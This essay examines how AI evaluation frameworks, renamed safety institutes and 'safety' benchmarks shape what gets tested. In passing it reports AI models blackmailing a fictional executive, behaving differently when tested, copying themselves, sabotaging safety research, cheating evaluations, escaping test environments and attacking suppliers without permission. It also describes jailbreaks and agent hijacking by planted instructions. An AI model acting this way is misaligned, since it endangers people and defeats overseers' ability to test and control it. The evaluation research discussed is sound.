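The name could still have influenced the group's earlier decision about what kind of thing to assess. Metzinger objected to "trustworthy AI" on the grounds that only people can be trustworthy, and that a corporation or government with bad aims will do more harm if its AI is good. Suppose a government buys face recognition to identify people at protests. The system could be equally accurate for every ethnic group, secure against hackers and thoroughly documented, with an officer approving each match. It would do well on most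 of the seven requirements, and each improvement would leave the protesters worse off. Metzinger and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh repeated the point in 2020 in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background), though they still called the emphasis on trustworthiness ethically laudable.

A phrase like "trustworthy AI" makes it easy to inspect the software and forget its owner, though it doesn't force anyone to. The draft's definition covered the use of AI as well as its development, and a conscientious assessor would reject the protest system because it violates fundamental rights.

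A commercial aim probably shaped both the name and the list. The draft said that ethics should inspire "a unique brand of AI" and that trust would lead more people to use it. In an interview with Forschung & Lehre (2021), Metzinger said that Europe had lost parts of the technology race to the United States and China, and that ethically trustworthy technology was meant to be its selling point. He thought the basic idea was right. But people building a brand have reason to pick an attractive adjective and to avoid publishing a list of products that nobody may sell, which could explain both the name and the missing red lines without either having caused the other.

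### The American list

In January 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework, which describes a trustworthy AI system as valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the rest, because a system that gives wrong answers isn't useful even if it protects privacy well.

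The table compares the headings of the two lists. "Yes" means that an evaluator working through the headings would probably look for the failure.

| Failure | EU requirements (2019) | NIST characteristics (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in unfamiliar conditions | Yes | Yes |
| Worse results for some groups of people | Yes | Yes |
| Leaks of personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody can overrule or stop the system | Yes | Partly, under "safe" |
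| Damage to the environment | Yes | No, though other parts of the framework mention it |
| The system works well but serves a harmful purpose | Partly, through the check on fundamental rights | No, though other parts of the framework ask about purpose |
| The model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use | No | No |
| The model deceives the people supervising it | No | No |

An evaluator could put deception under "safe" or "robust", since both words are broad, but nothing in the EU or US list prompts her to. The experiments in which Claude models blackmailed a fictional executive tested for a failure that has no heading in either list.

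The lists may be similar because the word "trustworthy" leads people to the same few properties or, just as plausibly, because both bodies read the same literature, in which privacy, fairness and transparency had been standard topics for years. Deception by a model was a minor topic in 2019, and committees that summarise a field tend to leave out what it has only just begun to study.

NIST's list can also change while its name stays the same. In 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which writes text and makes images, listing twelve risks, including confident false statements and help with making weapons. In July 2025 the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. None of the seven characteristics names those subjects, although fairness is close to the last.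 A company that advertises "trustworthy AI" in line with NIST should say which version it means.

### What people forget when a list leaves it out

Once a list exists, it can affect people who had no part in writing it. The best-known evidence is an experiment on fault trees, diagrams engineers use to trace a failure to its possible causes. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein published the experiment in 1978 and describe it in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980). They asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start, and to estimate how many of the delays were due to each cause on a diagram.

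One group saw six named causes: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine and mischief such as vandalism. The other two groups saw only three. Every diagram ended with a branch called "All Other Problems", and the instructions warned that the named causes probably didn't cover everything.

Students who saw the full diagram attributed 19.5 of every 100 failures to the starting system, 14.4 to the ignition, 5.1 to mischief and 7.8 to other problems. When the researchers deleted the first three branches, "other" should have risen to 46.8 to include those failures, but it rose only to 14.0. When they instead deleted the battery, fuel and engine branches, "other" should have risen to 61.1 but reached only 22.7.

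The students answered almost as if the deleted causes did not exist. If they had forgotten starting, ignition and mischief completely, and shared out all 100 failures among the remaining branches in the old proportions, they would have put 7.8 ÷ 0.611, or 12.8, under "other" and 43.2 under the battery. They actually put 14.0 under "other" and 43.2 under the battery.

| Who saw which diagram | "Other" on the full diagram | If people forget the deleted causes | What people answered | What it should have been |
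|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, without starting, ignition and mischief | 7.8 | 12.8 | 14.0 | 46.8 |
| Students, without battery, fuel and engine | 7.8 | 16.7 | 22.7 | 61.1 |
| Mechanics, without starting, ignition and mischief | 6.0 | 9.7 | 21.5 | 44.1 |

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as laypeople. That seems a little harsh, because on the same shortened diagram the mechanics' figure for "other" rose by 41% of the amount it should have, and the students' by only 16%. But the two groups of mechanics had only 13 and 16 people, so the size of their advantage is uncertain, and their figure for "other" was still less than half of what it should have been.

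The figures for what "other" should have been come from people who saw the full diagram, and nobody checked them against garage records. The experiment therefore shows that two groups with similar knowledge gave inconsistent answers when only the diagram differed. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also gave a lower overall chance that a car would fail to start. An AI evaluator with a short list might likewise conclude that the whole system is safer than it is.

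Psychologists disagree about why this happens. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may not think of an ignition fault when nothing reminds them of it (availability). They may be unsure where it belongs and count it under "battery" (ambiguity). Or they may assume that whoever drew the diagram included everything important (credibility). If credibility matters, a list from 52 official experts could mislead people more than a list from a student, because readers have more reason to think it complete.

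### Checklists and fraud

People in the car experiment made estimates. Evaluators also have to examine evidence and reach a verdict, which is closer to what auditors do when they look for fraud. Karen Pincus (1989), in *The Efficacy of a Red Flags Questionnaire for Assessing the Possibility of Fraud*, asked auditors to assess a company and gave some of them a questionnaire about warning signs. Auditors with the questionnaire considered a wider and more uniform range of evidence. But when the company was committing fraud, they rated fraud as less likely than those without the questionnaire did. When the company was honest, the questionnaire made no detectable difference.

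Pincus's result suggests that auditors who worked without a list were better at telling the two companies apart. Without the honest company in the design, a critic could say that these auditors were just more suspicious of everybody.

Stephen Asare and Arnold Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools in a Fraud Setting*, found much the same for a checklist based on the auditing standard then in force. In a case where fraud was present, auditors who used the checklist rated the risk of fraud lower than those who didn't. Auditors given a standard audit program, a ready-made list of procedures, also planned less effective tests for fraud than auditors who had to design their own. The second finding is perhaps more worrying for AI, because a company that adopts a ready-made set of safety tests is in a similar position to the auditors given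 a standard program.

One possible reason is that many reassuring answers can make a serious problem look minor. Suppose an auditor's questionnaire has 60 items and 57 raise no concerns. The other three may then seem minor, even if one of them is that the finance director refuses to let anyone see the bank statements. An auditor without a questionnaire might pay more attention to that refusal. Similarly, an AI system could pass checks on privacy, accuracy, documentation and fairness, leaving an evaluator less concerned about one strange transcript.

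Lists can still help, despite these experiments, because people working from memory leave out a great deal. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) reports three studies in which people listed what they wanted from important decisions of their own and omitted nearly half of the objectives they later recognised as relevant. The car experiment also supports lists, since the students who saw ignition on the diagram attributed 14 in 100 failures to it. A pharmacist who tests a medical chatbot without a list may never think to check whether it reveals other customers' prescriptions, and a list that included privacy would prompt that check.

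So a list helps most with failures that people already know about and tend to forget. It can do harm when the serious failure is missing from the list or is listed among dozens of items that turn out fine. The EU's seven requirements are still worth keeping despite both problems. Evaluators could spend some time looking for problems before they open the list, although neither auditing experiment tested that order.

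### Adding an entry for everything else

The obvious fix is to end every list with an entry for failures that nobody tested for. This helps prevent one common mistake, which is to assume that a program passed on anything the report leaves out. If the report on the pharmacy's chatbot includes the line "Privacy: not tested", a manager is less likely to assume that the chatbot protects privacy.

A vague entry on the list will help much less than a specific one. The students in the car experiment had an "All Other Problems" branch and a warning that the list was probably incomplete, but they still gave that branch far too little weight. The EU group's draft also warned that an assessment list "will never be exhaustive", and there is no reason to expect this warning to work better on software developers than a similar one did on mechanics.

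Naming the untested failures should work better, because the students gave proper weight to causes they could see. A reader learns much more from "We did not test whether the model behaves differently when it suspects a test" than from "other risks may exist". ARIA's exclusions for its cybersecurity work were this specific, and it also estimated how much of the problem the exclusions left out, which the students had badly misjudged.

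No one can name a failure that no one has thought of, such as Rowhammer before its discovery. But an organisation can estimate roughly how much its list misses from its own past incidents. If 20 of its last 100 serious incidents fitted no heading on the list it was using at the time, it should start by assuming that about a fifth of future ones won't fit either. Because AI changes so fast, that estimate is probably too low.

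If the pharmacy chain reads that leaked prescriptions were "not tested" and launches the chatbot anyway, its customers are no safer than before. The entry only prevents the chain from claiming afterwards that the report had cleared the chatbot.

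## What happened to testing when public institutes dropped the word "safety"

In 2025 the British and American governments dropped the word "safety" from the names of the public institutes that test advanced AI models for them. On 14 February the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and on 3 June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both kept testing models and publishing results, so anyone can compare what they tested for under each name.

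Economists would call these name changes natural experiments, because researchers can learn from them even though nobody made them for research. They are poor experiments, because the ministers who changed the names also changed the instructions, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The dates still help, since a new name can't have caused a change that came before it.

### What the British institute set out to test

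The British institute began in November 2023 with a wide remit. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, officials promised that it would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. The founding policy paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), set four priorities for testing: abilities that criminals and other attackers could misuse; effects on society, including biased outputs and "systemic discrimination"; the strength of safeguards; and loss of control. The paper also put "AI safety and security" in scope, fifteen months before "security" entered the institute's name.

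The UK government was inconsistent about whether "AI safety" included bias, even in the year it launched the institute. Its *AI Safety Summit introduction*, written for the summit at which the institute was launched, limited the discussion to misuse and loss of control. It acknowledged bias and misinformation as risks but left them to existing forums.

The institute did test for bias at first. AI Safety Institute (2024) describes two studies from its early months. In one, staff reused the prompts of an earlier study to see whether newer image generators still produced stereotypes, and found that they did. In the other, staff had a language model recommend careers to invented teenagers, varying the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations. They chose career advice because it could plausibly affect how much somebody earns. If a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, 93%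 of the model's answers suggested diplomacy and only 4% suggested becoming a historian. For the same teenager with less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%.

### "Won't change"

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the UK's Labour government, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. In the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he promised that the institute's work "won't change". A few paragraphs earlier, his department had written that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted both statements. It also quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, who objected that the government had explicitly cut bias out of the renamed institute's scope.

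Both statements could be true only if the institute hadn't been focusing on bias anyway. Ten days later, Kyle told MPs as much in a written statement, published as the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). He wrote that the team's work "doesn't centre on" free speech or on deciding what counts as bias, and that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had. But in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee on the same day, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias", which reads like a new decision rather than a description of existing practice. In both documents, he said that other programmes in his department would deal with bias.

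The AI Security Institute's published work mostly supports the statement. The table draws on the institute's index of posts up to late October 2026 and on the underlying reports.

| Failure | As the Safety Institute (November 2023 to February 2025) | As the Security Institute (February 2025 to October 2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with cyberattacks | Tested | Tested | Kept |
| Helping with chemical or biological weapons | Tested | Tested | Kept |
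| Safeguards that users can get around | Tested | Tested | Kept |
| Acting against users' wishes or escaping control | Tests of what AI agents can do alone | Also self-copying, sabotage, cheating and escape from test environments | Expanded |
| Political persuasion and misinformation | A demonstration with a fake social media persona | Large experiments with voters and other members of the public | Expanded |
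| Emotional dependence on chatbots | In the remit | Surveys and trials | Added |
| Helping with fraud and other ordinary crime | Cybercrime only | Tested by a new team | Added |
| Stereotypes, and advice that varies with class or sex | Two early studies | No published tests | Dropped by May 2024 |

The last row is the one that critics of the renaming cared about most, and its date is awkward for them.

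### Bias went first

In a February 2024 progress report, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, described the work on society as measuring how AI affects the people who talk to it and what tasks they use it for (Hogarth, 2024, *AI Safety Institute*). His description left out discrimination, which the founding paper had mentioned three months earlier. He also announced that Rumman Chowdhury, known for her work on algorithmic bias, would no longer be a research director, and that the neuroscientist Chris Summerfield would lead the work on society. Four days later the institute wrote that it would build on its bias studies by concentrating on "psychological and epistemic impacts", meaning what AI does to people's minds and beliefs.

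In May 2024 the institute published its first results from a round of tests on leading models. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* lists the areas covered as cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems. The results came two months before Labour took office and nine months before it renamed the institute, so neither the change of government nor the word "security" can explain why the tests didn't cover bias.

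Staffing is a more likely reason, though Hogarth, the chair, may have hired a neuroscientist because he had already decided that the institute would study psychology. He said in the 2025 press release that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security". That fairly describes the institute from about February 2024, but it's hard to reconcile with the test about the teenager who liked French and history.

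The AI Security Institute still planned to study career advice, but it was no longer looking for class bias. *Our Research Agenda*, which the institute published in May 2025, describes a plan to find out whether people who take an AI's advice on health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off. A model that steers rich teenagers towards jobs in embassies and poor ones towards jobs in archives could do well on that test, provided both groups were content.

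The renaming may still have made the absence of bias testing permanent. In 2024 a researcher who wanted to run another bias study could have cited the founding paper in support, but from February 2025 a manager could reject the proposal by quoting the minister. Nobody outside the institute knows whether this has happened, because the institute publishes the studies it runs but not the proposals it rejects.

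### What "security" didn't exclude

After its name changed, the institute continued to work on AI that misbehaves without a criminal behind it and to watch for risks to society. People who took the new name literally had expected otherwise. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, wrote that the institute no longer seemed to be focusing on AI running amok and had stopped watching for societal risks. That was a reasonable reading of the press release, which emphasized weapons, fraud and child abuse images.

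Ten days after the announcement, Kyle told MPs that risks could come "from the models themselves". In April 2025 the AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests the skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet. By December, when the institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models' success rate on part of RepliBench had risen from under 5% in 2023 to over 60%. In 2026 staff tested whether models would sabotage safety research, cheat in evaluations or break out of their closed test environments. That July, agents in one of the institute's own tests acted against real people. In September staff reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

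The institute's research on society also grew. It surveyed 2,028 people in the UK and found that 33% had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year. It also ran experiments comparing chatbots with ordinary web searches as a source of political information, and found that the two had almost the same effect on what people knew. Misinformation was one of the "social harms" in the 2023 launch announcement, and the institute studied it more thoroughly after dropping "safety" from its name. It also set up a Societal Resilience team, whose concerns include chatbots that have influenced young people towards self-harm.

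Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which often criticises the AI industry, warned that superficial testing "under the banner of security" could clear AI for military use before it was ready. By December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute had found a "universal jailbreak", a trick that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden question, for every system whose safeguards it had tested. Those published results don't suggest that it was approving systems too easily. But Khlaaf's warning was about military use, and the institute keeps its most sensitive work secret, so outsiders can't check whether she was right.

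The one clear addition that came with the new name was the criminal misuse team, which Kyle, the minister, announced in the same press release. Staff asked models questions such as how to embezzle from a company without the auditors noticing, and counted how often they got a substantial answer. The AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* advertised for more people to do this work. Because the name and the team were announced together, the timing can't show whether either led to the other.

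### The American institute's paperwork changed first

In the United States, the AI Safety Institute's research agreement changed before its name did. The institute belonged to NIST, the standards agency, and worked with a consortium of companies and universities that signed the agreement. In March 2025, less than two months into Donald Trump's second term, Will Knight reported in *Wired* that NIST had sent members a new version. It no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills it expected of them, and it asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". The old version had encouraged work on models that discriminate by race, gender, age or wealth.

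In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested two models before release, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both tests covered biology, cyberattacks and software development, and the Claude test also covered its safeguards. Neither covered fairness. The later deletion of "AI fairness" from the research agreements may well have discouraged outside researchers from working on fairness, but it didn't remove anything from the institutes' joint tests.

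The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the new name in June, along with a list of tasks. In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used in the name of national security. The department told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to compare American AI with that of adversaries, and to look for hidden back doors and "malign foreign influence" in the adversaries' systems. The list did not include the risk of losing control of American AI.

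### Testing for the party line

CAISI followed these instructions in its evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some of the tests were standard security work. In a hijacking test, an attacker plants instructions to divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as those running on leading American models. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

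CAISI also ran a new test, which counted how often each model repeated inaccurate or misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. The test measures only bias toward the Party, so it wouldn't penalize a model for repeating US government talking points just as often.

An order explains this test much better than the institute's name does, since neither "safety" nor "standards and innovation" would lead anyone to expect it. NIST describes the evaluation as a response to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. The June list had already included "malign foreign influence".

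CAISI dropped the political test but kept its name. In December 2025 it published an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English. That report had no results for hijacking or jailbreaks. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring of 2026, it published results only on capability and cost. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published in July, covered cyberattacks and continued the joint work the two institutes had done in 2024, before both were renamed.

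Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Lutnick in August 2026 to ask for an explanation. He complained that CAISI had stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models and that it had no permanent leader (Khanna, 2026). Collin Burns, who had led the weak-to-strong experiments at OpenAI, had lost the job of leading CAISI in April after four days.

| What evaluators looked for | As the AI Safety Institute | As CAISI (to July 2026) | Change |
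|---|---|---|---|
| Skill at cyberattacks | Both joint tests | All four evaluations of Chinese models | Kept |
| Skill at writing software | Both joint tests | The three evaluations up to May 2026 | Kept |
| Skill at biology that could be misused | Both joint tests | General science questions only | Missing from these reports, but still an official priority |
| Safeguards that users can get around | The Claude test | DeepSeek, September 2025 | Kept, then missing |
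| Agents that attackers can hijack | A separate study in January 2025 | DeepSeek, September 2025 | Kept, then missing |
| Repeating Communist Party narratives | No | September and December 2025 | Added, then missing |
| Price or popularity | No | The three evaluations up to May 2026 | Added |
| Worse treatment of some groups of people | No | No | Absent throughout |

The table compares only published reports, so "missing" means missing from those reports. CAISI may test for much more than it publishes. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, leading American companies agreed in 2026 to let a group that CAISI oversees test their models before release for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, but the government didn't disclose the terms.

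Price and popularity are measures of how American companies are doing against Chinese ones, not failures. The new priorities clearly widened what CAISI measured to include them, but don't seem to have dictated the results. Lutnick had responded to the first DeepSeek evaluation by announcing that "American AI dominates", and CAISI had found an American model cheaper to use than DeepSeek's best. But in 2026 it reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, which it would probably have left out if it were shaping its findings to suit its sponsors.

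Some of CAISI's other work does fit its name. NIST's list of updates includes a paper on the statistics of AI evaluation and another on monitoring AI systems already in use. A standards office might be expected to produce both papers, but an AI safety institute might have produced them too.

### A network and an adjective

Governments also renamed the group that links these institutes. *Our First Year* (Ilott and Leung, November 2024) reported that ten of them had formed an international network of AI safety institutes. By February 2026 it was called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In a joint exercise in July 2025, before the renaming, members tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information, assist fraud or create cybersecurity threats, and worked on better methods for such tests. Since then they have met to agree on good practice in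 evaluation. The new name suits that work, but members were already working on methods, so there is little change to explain. At least one institute still had "safety" in its name in May 2026, when the British institute signed an agreement with the Australian AI Safety Institute.

The Pentagon, by contrast, kept the label "Responsible AI" but changed what it meant. In 2020 it had adopted five principles under which AI was to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Equitable" committed it to minimising unintended bias. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy with a section meant to clarify "Responsible AI". He ruled out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a main criterion for buying AI, and asked for contracts that allow any lawful use.

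The 2020 principles and the 2026 strategy both use the word "responsible", so the word can't explain why an evaluator would check for different things under each. Under the principles, she would check whether a system that picks out suspects makes more mistakes with some ethnic groups. Under the strategy, she would check for political slant and for limits the manufacturer had placed on military use.

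### The name or the government

Commentators disagreed about what the American renaming meant. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a pivot from reducing long-term risk towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, called it a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". CAISI's work gives some support to both views, since it kept testing for cyberattacks and also began to measure market share. Carvao wrote that in AI governance "language is never neutral", but he also saw the new name as a sign of a deeper change in national priorities. If he is right, that change led to both the new name and the tests.

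The dates favour that explanation. The British institute stopped publishing bias tests a year before it was renamed, and NIST rewrote its agreements three months before the American institute was renamed. The same ministers announced the criminal misuse team and Lutnick's list of tasks on the same days as the new names. The political narratives test came three months after the American renaming, but it was done on instructions, and CAISI's published work later moved away from it without another change of name. Both programmes also kept testing whether a model can help someone attack a computer network, which was the core of their work.

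All this counts against a strong effect, in which changing an institute's name quickly changes its tests. It is much weaker evidence against a small or slow effect, because two institutes are a tiny sample and a direct order from a minister would hide any small effect of the name.

Comparing the renamed institutes with those that kept the word "safety" would help show whether the names mattered. If both groups published fewer bias studies after 2025, the cause was probably something else, such as a shift of interest towards AI agents. If only the renamed institutes published fewer, the name would be a more plausible cause but not a proven one, because a government that keeps "safety" in the title may also care more about bias.

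A better test would be possible if a government inherited a name it didn't choose. If a future British government told the AI Security Institute to study bias again but kept the name, and the studies resumed within a few months, the name would have had little effect. If the studies kept stalling because staff thought bias was outside a security institute's remit, the name would be affecting the work in a way ministers didn't intend. Minutes of planning meetings could show this sooner, especially if they recorded why managers rejected proposals.

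Testing the name's effect with an experiment would be easier than waiting for an election. A researcher could give 200 evaluators the same remit, budget and model, tell half of them that they work for an AI Safety Institute and half that they work for an AI Security Institute, and ask each for a list of twenty tests. This would at least prevent a change of minister from affecting the comparison.

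The new name may also change who applies for jobs, which might take time to detect. The British institute recruited dozens of researchers before February 2025, when it was still called a safety institute. People who apply now see "security" in the advertisement. A specialist in discrimination may decide not to apply, while a former fraud investigator may be more interested than before. If so, the staff in 2030 could choose different tests from the staff in 2024, even if nobody told them to.

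## Benchmarks named for safety, ethics or trust, and what they measure

AI institutes, whatever their names, publish much of their work as benchmark scores. Benchmarks such as ETHICS, TruthfulQA and HarmBench sound like tests of ethics, truthfulness and harm, but whether they measure those things is a question of construct validity. A bathroom scale, for example, has high construct validity for weight but very little for health, even though the two are related.

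Researchers have no reference standard for harmlessness like the known weight used to check a scale. Instead, they ask whether a test agrees with other tests of the same property and differs from tests of other properties. For AI, the main concern is that a test may measure general ability instead. If a truthfulness benchmark asks factual questions, a model that has learned more facts will score higher, whether or not it is more honest.

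### Separating safety from general ability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how far general ability explains safety scores. It covered 26 chat models and 27 base models, which have not yet been trained to be assistants.

1. They collected every model's scores on 12 tests of general ability, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense puzzles, and rescaled the tests so that each had the same average and spread.
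2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the 12 tests that separates the models most. For chat models, this one number captured 71% of the variation in the scores, because a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others. They used it as each model's capabilities score.
3. They turned every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant safer, and calculated its Spearman correlation with the capabilities score.

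A Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 if they match, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. For *n* models it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Here is an example with five invented models:

| Model | Rank on capability | Rank on benchmark A | Rank on benchmark B |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1 | 1 | 3 |
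| W | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| X | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Y | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Z | 5 | 4 | 2 |

On benchmark A, only Y and Z are out of place, by one rank each. The squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. On benchmark B, the squared differences add up to 26, so the correlation is 1 − 156/120 = −0.3.

The models rank on A almost exactly in order of how capable they are. A company could therefore expect a better score on A just from training a larger model, and announcing that score as a breakthrough in safety would be misleading. A may still measure something important.

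Capability doesn't explain the ranking on B, but safety may not either. A benchmark that scored models at random would also have a low correlation with capability, and Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation is not a sign of quality. Five models are also too few to tell. Ranking them at random would give a correlation of −0.3 or lower about a third of the time, and 0.9 or higher about 4% of the time.

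A small sample produced a false pattern in *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which compared two benchmarks for AI agents. Across seven models, the correlation between them was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02.

### The results in 2024

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. Of the 24 safety measures their main text reports for chat models, 11 have correlations with capability above 0.6. For comparison, the 12 capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, and the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82.

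| Subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Giving answers people prefer ("alignment") | MT-Bench 0.79, Chatbot Arena 0.62 |
| Knowing what is ethical | ETHICS 0.82 |
| Behaving ethically | MACHIAVELLI −0.50, sycophancy −0.67 |
| Bias | CrowS-Pairs 0.29, Discrim-Eval 0.33 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA 0.81 |
| Supervising AI that knows more than its supervisors | GPQA 0.78, QuALITY 0.89 |
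| Withstanding older attacks on text | ANLI 0.82, AdvGLUE 0.66, AdvGLUE++ 0.46 |
| Withstanding jailbreaks | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP −0.81 to −0.88 |

ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both count as tests of machine ethics, but more capable models did better on ETHICS and worse on MACHIAVELLI. ETHICS tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations. MACHIAVELLI puts the model in text adventure games and records whether it seeks power or harms people. A company that reported "better ethics" without naming the test could mean either that its model knows more about morality or that it behaves better.

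How researchers calculate a score can matter as much as which questions they ask. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while another measure, the root-mean-square calibration error, correlated at only 0.20. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence, so its calibration is perfect. A second model is right 95% of the time but always reports 85% confidence. The Brier score adds the squared calibration error to a penalty for being unreliable, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of right answers. The first model gets 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, and the second gets 0.01 + 0.0475, or about 0.06. Lower is better, so the second model gets a much better score despite its worse calibration.

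Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting general gains in ability as progress in safety. They suggest it happens because people assume anything from a safety team is safety research, because companies want good publicity, and because researchers want grants. They didn't measure any of these factors.

Ren and colleagues give one example of a label that continued to be used despite warnings from the benchmark's makers. BBQ is a bias benchmark with two kinds of question. Some can't be answered from the text, and these test whether a model falls back on stereotypes. For the others, the text states the answer, and the makers included them as a reading-comprehension check for comparison. Scores on the second kind had a 0.77 correlation with capability, but Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported them as a safety result.

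### Objections and replies

A benchmark that tracks capability can still measure a real harm. If a larger model gives patients fewer false answers, they are safer, even if the improvement didn't come from safety work. Ren and colleagues largely accept this, but argue that such problems will probably shrink as models improve, so safety researchers should work on the ones that won't. This is reasonable advice for allocating research funding, but it gives a hospital no reason to ignore a truthfulness score when choosing a model.

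The study's own results on weapons support the objection. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Its scores correlate with capability about as strongly as those of any benchmark in the study, but negatively, because more capable models contain more of this dangerous knowledge. The correlation means that the danger is growing, so it would be odd to treat it as evidence that WMDP doesn't measure danger.

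Another objection is that targeted work can raise a score that also rises with scale. If a laboratory retrains one model and its truthfulness score goes from 40% to 55% while its general ability stays the same, scale can't explain the gain. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers often start with such controls and later drop them. For example, early work on recognising damaged images adjusted for general ability, but later work moved away from doing so. Ren and colleagues prefer benchmarks designed to separate safety from capability. The objection seems right about controlled experiments, but their reply seems right about leaderboards, where companies compare different models without holding general ability constant.

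The correlations may also reflect the history of AI more than the benchmarks themselves. In a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post summarising the study (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a reader called shash42 pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training. Capability and safety would then rise together even if capability did nothing for safety. shash42 added that anyone could lower a correlation by choosing models that had received extra safety work. One of the researchers, adamk, agreed that the correlations are not causal and depend on the models in the sample, but defended them as a starting point for finding out which problems will persist as models grow.

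A second reader, nostalgebraist, noted that a company can exploit a benchmark only if the score rises a lot with capability. If every model scores between 70% and 72%, the scores could rank the models in exact order of capability, but nobody could advertise such a small difference as a great advance. adamk largely agreed, too.

### What later studies found

The 2024 study used models such as Llama-3 and Mixtral, which are now much less capable than the leading models. Desai and colleagues included newer models, about half of them released after October 2024, and confirmed part of the result. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability, positively or negatively, than with other benchmarks that had the same label.

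They also found that benchmarks sharing a safety label often ranked the same models differently. The scoring method predicted which benchmarks would agree better than the label did. Two tests that both used a language model as the judge tended to give similar rankings, even if one tested refusal and the other tested reasoning.

BBQ was among the benchmarks they examined closely. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to rankings on other bias tests. Yet BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models. If they stop at BBQ because it gives them a number for "bias", the name is narrowing what they evaluate,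 but BBQ's popularity and convenience could explain the choice just as well.

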